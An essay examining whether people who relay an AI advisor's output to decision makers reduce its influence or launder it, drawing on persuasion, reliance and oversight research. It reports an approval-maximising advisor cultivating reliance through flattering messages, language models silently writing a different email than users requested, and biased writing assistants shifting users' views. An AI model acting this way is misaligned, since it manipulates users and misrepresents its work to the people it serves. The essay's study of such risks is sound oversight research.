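# Whether human relays between an AI advisor and decision makers reduce its influence or launder it

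## How an AI's advice reaches a decision maker through other people

An AI advisor is an AI system that produces advice, such as a forecast, a recommendation or a summary of the evidence, for someone making a decision. Often the decision maker never sees the system. A staff member reads the output and passes it on, and the decision maker acts on the version that reaches them.

In a hypothetical case, a ministry is watching a foreign port. A language model processes several hundred reports and produces a two-page assessment, which includes a 65 per cent chance of an attack on the port within a month, a list of the reports behind that figure, and a note that most of them are over a year old. An analyst may check the old reports against newer ones, lower the figure, discard the assessment, or paste it into her own paper. Her section head has forty papers to clear that day and wants each on a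 single page, so he may cut the list of sources, ask for a firmer opening sentence, and sign. A briefer then has five minutes with the minister. He picks two or three points and answers questions from memory about a model he has never used. After hearing that the department expects an attack, the minister closes the consulate.

The analyst, the section head and the briefer are relays, meaning people who receive the AI's output and pass it on, whole, screened or rewritten, to someone else who decides. The natural comparison is with a direct channel, in which the minister reads the two pages or questions the model with nobody in between. The AI's influence is how much its output changes what the minister does, compared with having no such output.

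Decision makers relied on other people to gather and interpret information before AI. In *AI and expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes intelligence work as decision makers delegating their "senses and sense-making" to a service. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, sets out how analysts should pass AI output to decision makers. The analyst starts with several measures of the AI system, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data. She reduces these to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and then to one rating of "statistical confidence". That rating plays a small part in her choice of wording for the final assessment, which comes from a fixed scale of verbal terms. The UK government's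 *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* favours words over percentages because a figure such as 55 per cent would make most judgements look more precise than they are. Hughes and colleagues recommend the reduction, with fuller detail on request, because decision makers are short of time and vary greatly in what they know about AI.

### Forwarding, screening and rewriting

A human relay can forward an AI's output unchanged. A relay can also screen outputs, choosing which to pass on without changing their wording, or rewrite the advice, usually making it shorter and often mixing it with other material.

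In practice, forwarding, screening and rewriting an AI's output differ in what the decision maker can still find out. If an analyst forwards the output, the minister has everything the analyst had. If the analyst screens outputs, the minister sees the ones the analyst kept, unaltered, but not the ones the analyst discarded. If the analyst rewrites the output, the minister may be unable to tell which sentences came from the AI and which from the analyst, even if the rewriting improved the paper.

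People can move between these roles. The Dutch police introduced a learning algorithm that predicted where crime would occur, and assigned a group of intelligence officers to explain its predictions to police managers. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* follows those officers over 31 months, as they went from messengers to interpreters to curators and gained influence at each stage. They could not see how the algorithm reached its predictions, and eventually they replaced its predictions with their own judgement. This reduced the algorithm's influence, though possibly not its prestige, since a manager who still believed that the forecasts came from the algorithm would by then have been acting on an officer's opinion. *Hotspots and Blind Spots*, an earlier paper on the police work by Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman, likewise found that officers whose job was to support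 their colleagues increasingly steered what the police did.

### What a relay can do to the advice

Filtering means stopping or correcting wrong or manipulative advice more often than good advice. For example, an analyst might notice that a forecast rests on outdated reports and hold it back.

Added authority is the extra acceptance that advice gains from the relay's standing or the document's format rather than from a check of its content. For example, the minister would have doubted two pages from a chatbot but believes the same two pages under the department's crest. If the minister trusts the forecast more because the analyst checked it, that extra trust is earned and does not count as added authority. Advice is laundered when it gains added authority and its AI origin becomes hidden or stops mattering to the decision maker.

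Relays can also drop caveats, which are any statements of doubt, limits, method or source that a reader needs to judge a claim. In the port example, the caveat is that most of the reports are over a year old. The section head may cut it because space is short, without meaning to hide it.

One person can filter an AI's advice, lend it authority and remove its caveats all at once. Suppose an analyst strikes out the model's weakest claim, puts the rest into the ministry's template, and drops the caveat about old reports to fit the page. The minister's decision may be better or worse for it. These effects can also share a cause. At the UK's Department for Business and Trade, officials can use an AI tool when they prepare submissions, the papers that put a decision to a minister. Dennen and Chernbumroong (2026), in *From Redbox to DBT Assist*, point out that when an official puts an AI-generated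 summary into a submission, "their name is on it". That gives the official a reason to check the summary, but it also gives the minister a reason to believe it, whether or not the official checked.

### How researchers measure influence

The simplest measure of the AI's influence is the share of decisions that match its advice, but this share includes decisions that would have been the same without it. If a minister follows the AI's recommendation in 80 cases out of 100 but would have chosen the same course in 70 of those anyway, the AI accounts for only ten.

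Experiments deal with this by recording what people think before the advice arrives. In the judge-advisor design, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses and describes as a classic of the field, a participant makes a first judgement, sees the AI's advice, and then makes a final judgement. When the judgement is a number, researchers can compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

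If someone first estimates 40, sees advice of 80 and settles on 60, they have moved 20 of a possible 40 points, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. For yes-or-no judgements, this fraction can't be calculated, so researchers count how often people switch to the AI's answer.

A relay complicates the calculation. Suppose the AI's figure is 80, but the analyst lowers it to 70 before passing it to the minister, who again moves from 40 to 60. The weight is 20/30, or about 0.67, when measured against the analyst's message, but still 20/40, or 0.5, when measured against the AI's figure. A study that records only the minister's end of the chain will report 0.67, which reflects the minister's trust in the analyst at least as much as the AI's influence.

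Another approach is to give people different AI recommendations and measure how much of the difference remains in their decisions. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) did this with pension portfolios, and found that about 28 to 40 per cent of the gap between recommendations remained in the portfolios participants finally chose. If one recommendation put 20 percentage points more into shares than another, the final portfolios would differ by about 6 to 8 points. The advice changed how much risk people took, and what kind, but did not detectably improve their return for that risk, so we can't infer much about the benefit of advice from its influence.

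For that reason it helps to count right and wrong advice separately. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) does so for yes-or-no decisions with two rates. The hit rate (HR) is how often people who were wrong take correct advice. The false alarm rate (FAR) is how often people who were right take wrong advice. If p_H is the person's accuracy alone and p_AI is the AI's, accuracy after advice is:

p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

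The terms cover the cases in which both were right, the person was right and rejected bad advice, or the person was wrong and took good advice. Suppose the person is right 60 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. If the person takes half of all conflicting advice without telling good from bad, accuracy is 70 per cent. Taking half of the good advice and a tenth of the bad raises it to about 75 per cent, and taking all of it gives 80 per cent. When the AI is this much better than the person, reluctance to take advice lowers accuracy, and even a fairly good ability to tell good advice from bad does not make up for the good advice rejected. When the person is more accurate than the AI, taking more advice can do harm.

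A relay's pass rate is the share of the AI's recommendations that the relay sends on, counted separately for right and wrong ones. An analyst who passes on 90 per cent of the right recommendations and 40 per cent of the wrong ones is filtering out errors, while one who passes on 65 per cent of each is only sending less. Uptake is the probability that the decision maker acts on a recommendation they receive. The outcome depends on both, since filtering may bring no net benefit if the decision maker becomes more likely to act on the errors that still get through.

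### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less checking than it deserves. For example, a nurse might see a low risk score on the screen and skip an examination she would otherwise have done.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, in which people discount advice because a machine produced it, or abandon a system after watching it make a mistake, even when it does better than the alternative. Something like it appeared in an exercise run by Hughes and colleagues, in which 16 senior British officials responded to a notional AI system's findings about a threat to an election. The officials scrutinised the findings much more than they usually would other intelligence, and asked for corroboration from sources they could interpret.

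People over-trust AI advice in some cases and under-trust it in others. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) reviews research in which people over-rely on automation, under-use it, or reject it after errors, as well as experiments in which people follow advice more closely when they believe it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. In a chain of relays, these tendencies can act at more than one point. An analyst with automation bias may pass on a bad forecast that the minister would have distrusted had they known it came from an AI, while an analyst with algorithm aversion may stop a good forecast that the minister would have used. Knowing how people react to AI on average is not enough to determine which happens more often.

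### Where staff now pass on AI output

Governments have publicly described several such arrangements. According to the Institute for Government, more than 1,000 people in two departments had access to Redbox before the British government's central AI team retired it in December 2025. The tool could summarise the policy recommendations in submissions. The trade department's version, DBT Assist, includes a tool that checks the quality of submissions before they go to decision makers. In the United States, Pentagon officials say they use AI to generate reports for members of Congress. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) puts the number of Pentagon workers using the department's GenAI.mil platform at 1.5 million.

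CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis announced in April 2026 that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, the sentences a busy reader is most likely to see. He promised that the AI would not do the analysts' thinking for them, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The agency has also produced a report that no person helped to write, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

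Hospitals and companies also have people who relay an AI's advice to decision makers. A nurse reads a software alert and decides whether to call the physician. An aide turns a model's market forecast into one slide for the chief executive.

The arrangement matters for oversight because institutions tend to count the person relaying the advice as a safeguard. GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) noted, as reassurance, that humans would remain part of the process. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), which the CIA published, has officers moving from collecting data to overseeing AI systems, verifying their outputs and communicating the results. An officer with a deadline can communicate a result without verifying it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that the strongest research on human oversight rejects the reassurance, since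 people who keep formal authority over a decision may still defer to the machine. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that a reviewer can become a rubber stamp, and say that avoiding this takes time, information, incentives and enough engagement to contest the output. The section head with forty papers is short of time, at least. A failure can have serious consequences, if The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* is right about how far one false report travelled.

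### Direct evidence and evidence by analogy

Direct evidence about relays comes from cases where an AI produced the advice, a person passed it on, and someone else decided, as in the Dutch police study. That study covered one organisation and had no matching group of managers who read the predictions themselves, so it shows how relays behave but not how much difference they made.

The evidence comes by analogy, from studies of people passing on information that other people produced. Intelligence services, hospitals and banks were dropping caveats and lending authority to the information they relayed long before language models existed, and researchers have studied this for decades. How well the analogy holds depends on what causes the effect. A briefer with five minutes will cut a caveat about old sources whether a person or a model wrote it, so findings about time and page limits should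 carry over fairly well. Findings about screening are less safe to apply. An analyst who doubts a colleague's report can phone the colleague, and knows from experience what that colleague tends to get wrong. She may have neither advantage with a model, and its mistakes may be written as fluently as its correct answers.

Most experiments on AI advice, including the pension study, fit neither description, because the participant who reads the advice also makes the decision. They measure the direct channel, which provides a baseline for judging a relay. A few designs come closer to testing a relay. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked people whether they would let an AI draft the advice they give to their friends, which would make each of them a relay. But it measured which AI advisor participants chose, not what a friend would have done with the advice.

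## The case that human relays reduce an AI's influence

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined whether an AI would be safe if it could only answer questions, a system they called an Oracle AI. They feared that a machine more intelligent than people might steer the future towards flawed goals, and concluded that restricting it to answering questions might make it safer but would not remove the danger. One weakness of the restriction is that somebody reads the answers and acts on them, so an oracle that can persuade its reader can still affect the world.

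A relay splits the reader's job between two people. In the port example, the analyst reads the AI's output and the minister decides about the consulate. Those who see relays as a safeguard expect this to weaken the AI's influence for four reasons. The AI can't argue with the minister. The minister never gets into the habit of relying on it. The analyst knows the case and will take the blame for mistakes. And people often change or reject what an AI suggests.

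### Cutting off the conversation

If a minister using a model directly tells it that a forecast looks doubtful, the model can respond with more evidence or a better-chosen argument, which a two-page paper can't do.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more persuasive AI is in conversation than in a written message. In three survey experiments with 76,977 people in the UK, language models tried to change participants' minds about political issues. Participants rated their agreement with an opinion on a 100-point scale before and after. Some read a 200-word persuasive message from the model instead of talking to it. With GPT-4o, a conversation moved opinions 2.94 percentage points further than the message did, making it 41 per cent more persuasive. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 per cent.

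These figures imply that the message alone moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. A relay who only turned the conversation into a page of text would therefore remove roughly a third of the persuasive effect. This is a rough estimate, since nobody in these experiments passed the message on.

Tailoring may explain less of the gap than the argument implies. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, long enough to cover far more material than 200 words, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of answering objections from the effect of presenting more arguments. Across the experiments, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion, while personalising the model's arguments added only 0.43 points in total. If volume matters most, a briefer who has five minutes and picks three points weakens the AI's case just by shortening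 it, even if the minister didn't intend to argue.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much larger gap in a field experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Among people who had been using an ordinary chatbot, a single open conversation about the policy moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effects were 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the first group never saw the chatbot mention the policy. When it did, the relevant sentences typically totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

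That result supports the idea that an AI needs sustained argument to persuade people. But a minister reads a departmental paper because it bears on a decision they have to make, so the paper is more like Hackenburg and colleagues' 200-word message than a passing remark about basic income.

Conversation can also influence people when the AI isn't trying to persuade them. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) compared a fixed AI-written passage with conversations in which models were instructed to help people think through dilemmas without recommending anything. It reports that conversation shifted people's value priorities towards personal concerns, but only temporarily.

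By contrast, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no significant difference between eight tests that used single messages and four that used interactive conversations. However, it measured how persuasive models were relative to humans in each format, so it would miss the effect of conversation if conversation makes both similarly more persuasive. Twelve tests also give an imprecise estimate.

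When a human relays the AI's advice, the minister can argue with the briefer but not with the AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than human persuaders, including elite debaters, in conversations about UK policy. The relay therefore probably makes the argument for the AI's advice less persuasive, although a briefer whom the minister knows and trusts may do better in person than a debater typing to a stranger.

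Most of these studies measured opinions, but influencing a decision maker means changing what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition, but that effects on attitudes did not correlate with effects on behaviour. A relay that reduces the change in opinion by a third may therefore not reduce the change in decisions by the same amount.

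### Preventing a long relationship

A minister who used the same model every day might gradually stop checking its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later can't reconstruct the route alone. The driver has lost the habit of overruling the advice, though their goals haven't changed.

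Oberman turns this into a mathematical model. In each round, a person either follows the advisor's message or does what they would have done anyway. The probability that they follow it is ε, which changes from round to round:

next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Because of the factor (1 − ε), each message adds less as reliance ε approaches its maximum. Since η depends on the message, the advisor can raise ε by choosing what to write.

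The advisor's reward is the user's approval. The advisor can send the most helpful answer, which gets full approval and leaves ε unchanged. Or it can cultivate reliance with an engaging or flattering message that is slightly less useful, which lowers approval by c that round. Users who rely on the advisor more also approve of it more, by α × ε in every round, so whether cultivating reliance raises total approval depends on how long the relationship lasts.

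In Oberman's example, c is 0.1, α is 1, η is 0.01 and reliance doesn't fade. The user starts at ε = 0, and the advisor values approval in each round at 95 per cent of approval in the round before. A cultivating message in the first round loses the advisor 0.1 of approval and raises ε to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in each later round, before discounting. After discounting, the added approval totals about 0.097 over fifteen rounds, less than the 0.1 lost, and about 0.102 over sixteen. An advisor that maximises approval will therefore never cultivate reliance in fifteen-round sessions, but will in sixteen-round ones. If the relationship has no end and the other values stay the same, cultivating is worthwhile for 64 rounds, by which time the user follows the advice about 47 per cent of the time.

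Oberman then considers possible safeguards. A check at launch might show that the user ignores the advisor, but it does not guarantee that this will last, because the advisor's messages can keep raising ε. An externally imposed cap on ε limits how much the user can lose. In the example, the user can secure a share of 1 − ε of the value whatever the advisor does, so a cap of 0.2 would protect at least 80 per cent of it. The advisor would still have a reason to build reliance up to the cap.

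A memory reset, which returns ε to zero after a set number of rounds, removes the advisor's reason to cultivate the user if it comes early enough. But it doesn't limit reliance within a session, which could be high if the advisor builds rapport quickly or if the user still trusts the advisor after the reset. Neither safeguard undoes harm that has already happened, such as the minister closing the consulate on the advisor's advice.

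Oberman's model has one advisor, one person and no relay, but some of its results carry over. The minister in the port example gets no messages from the AI, and an analyst who rewrites the output will usually take out the flattery, so the AI has little way to build a habit in the minister. Replacing the analyst from time to time works like a reset, if the new analyst doesn't inherit the old one's trust. A departmental rule that no warning may rest on AI output alone is something like a cap.

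The analyst's own scepticism, however, can wear away with use, so it doesn't count as a cap, which has to hold whatever happens in the interaction. Oberman raises the same worry about institutions, since the people who enforce their limits are users too. The minister may also develop a habit of trusting the analyst, and could come to trust them much more than they would have trusted a chatbot. Both the analyst's reliance on the model and the minister's reliance on the analyst would then need tracking.

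The figures of fifteen and sixteen rounds depend on the parameters chosen, so a department can't use them to decide how often to rotate its staff. The model also leaves out people who use advice to form a different plan of their own, which is a large part of what a good analyst does.

Evidence that reliance builds up in this way is mixed. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, participants' trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale during the month of use before it began arguing about basic income. Over the next eight weeks, however, weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the chatbot's effect on opinions. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The experiment concerned opinions about one policy, not people's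 readiness to follow advice, so it tests Oberman's assumption only indirectly.

### Knowing the case and answering for it

An analyst who has covered the port for years may know that the navy there holds an exercise every spring, or that her service stopped trusting one of the sources last month. The model can't account for this if nobody gave it the information, and a minister reading the forecast alone probably wouldn't know it either. A nurse who can see the patient has the same advantage over a software alert. This advantage should shrink as departments connect models to more of their own files, because it depends on information the model lacks.

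Checking facts may be particularly useful when an AI is trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An analyst who has time to check a long, confident argument may therefore find more errors in it.

The analyst is also accountable for the report that carries her name. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Choose Your Agent* that professionals have good reason to keep control of high-stakes decisions, because someone who delegates to an AI may have to answer for an error they never had the chance to catch. This is their interpretation, not a measured result, and players in their experiment risked only part of a bonus.

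Accountability may make the analyst more cautious but no more accurate. If she passes on a false alarm and the minister closes the consulate, she will have to answer for it, whereas if she withholds a correct forecast, people may never find out. This gives her a reason to pass on fewer of the AI's warnings, right or wrong, which reduces the AI's influence without separating the good warnings from the bad. The incentive could reverse if the department logs every forecast, because an analyst who overruled one that came true would have to explain why, making it safer to agree with the AI.

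### Changing and rejecting suggestions

Dutch police officers eventually replaced an algorithm's predictions with their own, which is direct evidence that human relays can override an AI. The experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives more detail about how people override an AI, although its participants were acting for themselves, not as relays.

In the experiment, 243 people played a bargaining game in groups of three, trading coloured chips whose value differed from player to player. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of optional help from the same language model. An "Advisor" suggested a move, which the player could edit or ignore. A "Coach" commented on a move the player had already drafted. A "Delegate" made the move itself, and the player could not veto it.

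The Coach had very little influence. Players kept their first decision to accept or reject a trade 96 per cent of the time, even when the Coach recommended the opposite, and only 30.5 per cent changed an offer after its feedback. But these players had made up their minds before they saw the advice. An analyst who reads the model's assessment before forming a view is more like the players with the Advisor, who resisted much less. When they asked it for an offer, they sent that offer unchanged 70.6 per cent of the time, though they used the Advisor for only about 55 per cent of their offers.

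Players asked for help with accept-or-reject decisions less often as the game went on, whereas reliance grows in Oberman's model. However, each game lasted only nine turns, and nobody had designed the AI to encourage reliance.

People's resistance to the AI did not clearly help them. In games with the Advisor, accepted trades that began with AI help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players proposed unaided. Players who edited the AI's offers made them smaller more often than larger. Only groups with the Delegate seemed to do better than groups without AI, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Zhu and colleagues call the players a "human filter", but the players were holding back good advice. The researchers add that modest, even trades can build goodwill, which would matter more among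 colleagues than among strangers in a single game.

The time limit may have exaggerated players' resistance to the AI. Players had 60 seconds for each proposal, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond, so ignoring it was quicker. In an office, forwarding the model's text is usually quicker than writing something new, so time pressure could lead a section head with forty papers to pass on the AI's work unread.

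### When the relay is the one exposed

The main objection to this argument is that someone still has to talk to the AI. The analyst, instead of the minister, can argue with the model for hours and may use it every day for years. If the model persuades her, the minister will hear its case from a trusted colleague.

Defenders of relays can reply that an institution has more control over its analysts than over its ministers and can, for example, train them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments in which 3,208 Americans talked to a model that was trying to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that models can have instructions to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in views by 48 per cent, without significantly reducing trust in generative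 AI in general.

That is a large effect for a warning of a few sentences, but a minister could read the same warning. The result shows that people can learn to resist an AI, but it doesn't show that a relay is safer than a direct channel. The experiments also couldn't show whether the warning made people better at rejecting bad advice in particular or only harder to persuade, because the topics were political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides.

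Analysts are easier to check and rotate than ministers. Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders can look for it. A second analyst who hadn't used the chatbot could read the first one's conversations. But in Oberman's model, a message can build reliance while recommending what the person would have done anyway, so a reviewer checking each message for bad recommendations would find nothing wrong with it. Checking the analyst would be more useful. The department could, for instance, give her some forecasts it knows to be wrong and see whether she passes on more of them over the months.

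A new analyst doesn't know the port or the kinds of mistake the model tends to make there, so a department that rotates its analysts often enough to keep them sceptical may leave them knowing too little to recognise a bad forecast. Oberman notes a similar drawback of memory resets, which discard useful continuity.

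## The case that human relays launder an AI's influence

The opposite view is that a relay can increase an AI's influence without changing a word of its output, because the minister mistakes the forecast for a colleague's judgement and is more willing to act on it.

### What counts as laundering

A human relay launders an AI's advice when the advice gains authority and the decision maker no longer knows or cares that it came from an AI. This added authority is hard to distinguish from the trust a relay earns by checking the content.

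Suppose the minister would close the consulate 40 per cent of the time after reading the model's forecast directly, and 70 per cent of the time after reading it in the analyst's paper. The analyst's checking may justify some of that 30-point increase. If she checked half of the reports behind the forecast, and a minister who knew exactly how much she had checked would close the consulate 55 per cent of the time, then her checking justifies 15 points. The other 15 come from the authority the forecast gains by appearing in her paper. If she checked nothing, all 30 points come from that added authority.

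After learning what the analyst did, the minister would trust laundered advice less but would still trust an honest endorsement. This test only works if the minister reacts sensibly. A minister with strong algorithm aversion might drop a thoroughly checked forecast just because a model wrote it, and the fall in trust would then reflect the aversion, not laundering.

Laundering can happen without anyone intending it, and even when the advice is right. An analyst who verifies two of ten claims in good faith, then sends all ten under her name, launders the other eight if the minister trusts them all equally. If she verifies all ten but doesn't mention the model, she hasn't laundered anything, though she has removed some of the provenance, the record of where a claim came from and who handled it. Disclosing the model's role doesn't guarantee protection, because ministers will probably stop reading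 a footer about AI assistance if every paper in the ministry has the same one.

### Sending text without noticing a change

A relay can put her name to a message she never meant to send. Yang (2026) tested this with 360 American adults in *When History Overrides Intent*. Participants managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging other investors to back it. Later in the story, the lead investor withdrew $6,000. Every participant then chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment.

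One group of 60 people received the letter they had asked for, and 53 of them (88.3 per cent) sent it. Another group of 60 received a letter that only suspended the investment, and nothing flagged the difference. In that group, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven sent a cancellation letter and eight sent nothing. The second group rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than the first group did.

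Other participants had an assistant that openly challenged the decision before drafting anything. Only 47 to 60 per cent sent a letter, but every letter sent was the cancellation they had asked for. The silent substitution changed what people did, whereas open argument made them hesitate. That weakens the case for relays as a safeguard, because a relay who keeps the AI from talking to the minister does not stop it from changing a sentence in a draft.

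The experiment doesn't establish that 45 people failed to notice the change. When asked, 34 of them said they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 said they still wanted to cancel it. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have missed the change, agreed with it, or adjusted their answers to fit what they had done. Many were ambivalent, since 26 of the 60 people with the obedient assistant also favoured suspension by the end. The clearest cases are the 11 people whose letter contradicted their stated wish, about 18 per cent of the group.

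The set-up also made mistakes harder to fix than they would be in an office. Participants couldn't edit the letter themselves, and if they asked only for a change of tone, the assistant returned the same substitution in tighter prose. Yang had scripted all of the assistant's replies. Nobody received the letters, so the experiment didn't measure how much readers would have trusted them.

Real models make such substitutions. In another of Yang's tests, six language models each helped a simulated founder prepare to take a company public. The founder then decided to keep the company private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 runs, the model instead wrote an email announcing a pause or delay. It withheld the email in 45 runs and wrote the requested email in nine.

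In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 people in the UK to write paragraphs giving their political opinions. An AI then wrote a version from each writer's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writers were free to edit it until it reflected their view. They changed the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, usually very slightly, and preferred it to their own 63 per cent of the time. The study also tested people who read the paragraphs.

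Readers who didn't know about the AI rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs as 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale, and the paragraphs as 23.4 points more informative. Writers near the bottom of the confidence range seemed 18.3 points more confident with AI, compared with 2.6 points for those near the top. A minister who looks for hesitation in an analyst's prose would therefore lose much of that signal when the analyst writes with AI.

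In a follow-up experiment, readers decided how much of a 20p stake to entrust to a paragraph's writer, and they entrusted 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. In another, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further than human-written ones did. Both effects were larger (2.49p and 2.87 points) where the AI had most changed readers' impression of the writer. Where the AI had changed that impression little, trust rose only slightly and the paragraphs were not clearly more persuasive.

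These results come close to direct evidence of laundering, since people passed on AI text as their own and readers trusted them more for it. But readers thought a person had written every paragraph, so the experiments measure the effect of the AI's wording without measuring how much a person's name adds to it, which laundering also depends on. Measuring that would require showing some readers the same paragraph with an AI named as its author. Röttger and colleagues also note that people may edit more carefully when their job depends on it.

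*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. Some users appeared to send personal messages exactly as Claude had scripted them, and a few later expressed regret, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort someone's beliefs, values or actions, and these were concentrated in subjects such as relationships rather than technical work.

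### Persuading the relay first

An analyst may instead read the whole forecast and agree with it because the model has already changed her mind. If the minister asks whether she believes it, she will truthfully say yes.

A model can do this by helping her write, without arguing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers configured to favour one side. The assistant affected both the opinions in their posts, as rated by independent judges, and their answers to a survey afterwards. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that people with the biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as people who wrote alone.

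Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two later experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with more than 2,500 participants. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while a model offered to complete their sentences with arguments for one side. On a five-point scale, their views ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than the views of people who got no suggestions. The shift also appeared among participants who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those helped by the model called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

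The participants who accepted none of the model's text are the most relevant to relays. If an analyst worked as they did, a reviewer comparing her paper with the model's output would find no sentences in common, and a rule that staff must declare AI-written text would not apply to her. The minister would get a version of the model's view, and neither the minister nor the analyst could recognise it as the model's.

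*Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests how this happens. People writing with an assistant stop searching their own memories for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen. An analyst working this way could examine every suggestion carefully and still leave out the navy's spring exercise because no suggestion brought it to mind.

As a precaution, an analyst can write down her own view first. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind both sets of experiments, told Science News he does this. It makes the AI's influence visible but doesn't prevent it. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of faces was more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their first answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed, and almost never when it agreed.

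Warnings seem to do less in co-writing than in open debate. Orchinik and Rand's short warning nearly halved the effect of a persuasive conversation. But Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants remained strongly susceptible despite a disclaimer, and warnings about specific distortions didn't make Röttger and colleagues' writers edit more or like the AI's text less. The warnings were worded differently, so we can't conclude that co-writing is harder to resist. It may be, though, because people who accept a suggested end to a sentence, unlike people in a debate, may not know that they are being argued with.

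In these studies, the researchers deliberately biased the writing assistants and asked participants about matters of opinion. A model might have less influence on the analyst's forecast of an attack, because the forecast will turn out right or wrong and she has reports to test it against. But even a change of mind that faded within a week would matter if her paper went to the minister the same afternoon.

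### One model behind several reports

A minister who doubts one analyst can ask others. Suppose that three sections of the ministry each predict whether there will be an attack, that each is right 70 per cent of the time, and that all three now expect one. If they worked independently, the chance of all three being right is 0.7³, or 0.343, and the chance of all three being wrong is 0.3³, or 0.027. Given that they agree, the probability that they are right is:

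0.343 / (0.343 + 0.027) ≈ 0.93

If all three reports copied the same model's output, the minister has only one forecast, and the probability that it is right is still 0.70. A minister who mistakes the copies for independent reports will put the risk of error at 7 per cent when it is 30 per cent.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) gives the chance that K independent advisers who agree are right as 1/(1 + (q/p)^K), where each adviser is right with probability p and wrong with probability q.

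Copying removes most of the benefit even if it happens only some of the time. Suppose the three sections work independently half the time and all copy the same output the other half. Copied reports always agree, while independent ones would all agree only 37 per cent of the time, so about 73 per cent of the unanimous sets reaching the minister would be copies. A unanimous set would be right about 76 per cent of the time.

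Too much agreement can be a warning. Three independent sections with this accuracy should disagree in most cases, so a ministry whose papers never conflict should look into why. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortfall in disagreement a "dissent deficit", but only after allowing for easy questions and differences in accuracy, which can also increase agreement.

Giving each section a different company's model may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions with known answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The 0.77 figure probably overstates how much the models share, because it measures all forecasts on a question against the same yes-or-no outcome. Two forecasters who independently answered "about 50 per cent"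 to everything would have almost perfectly correlated errors. The models are also older, though newer ones could still share training data.

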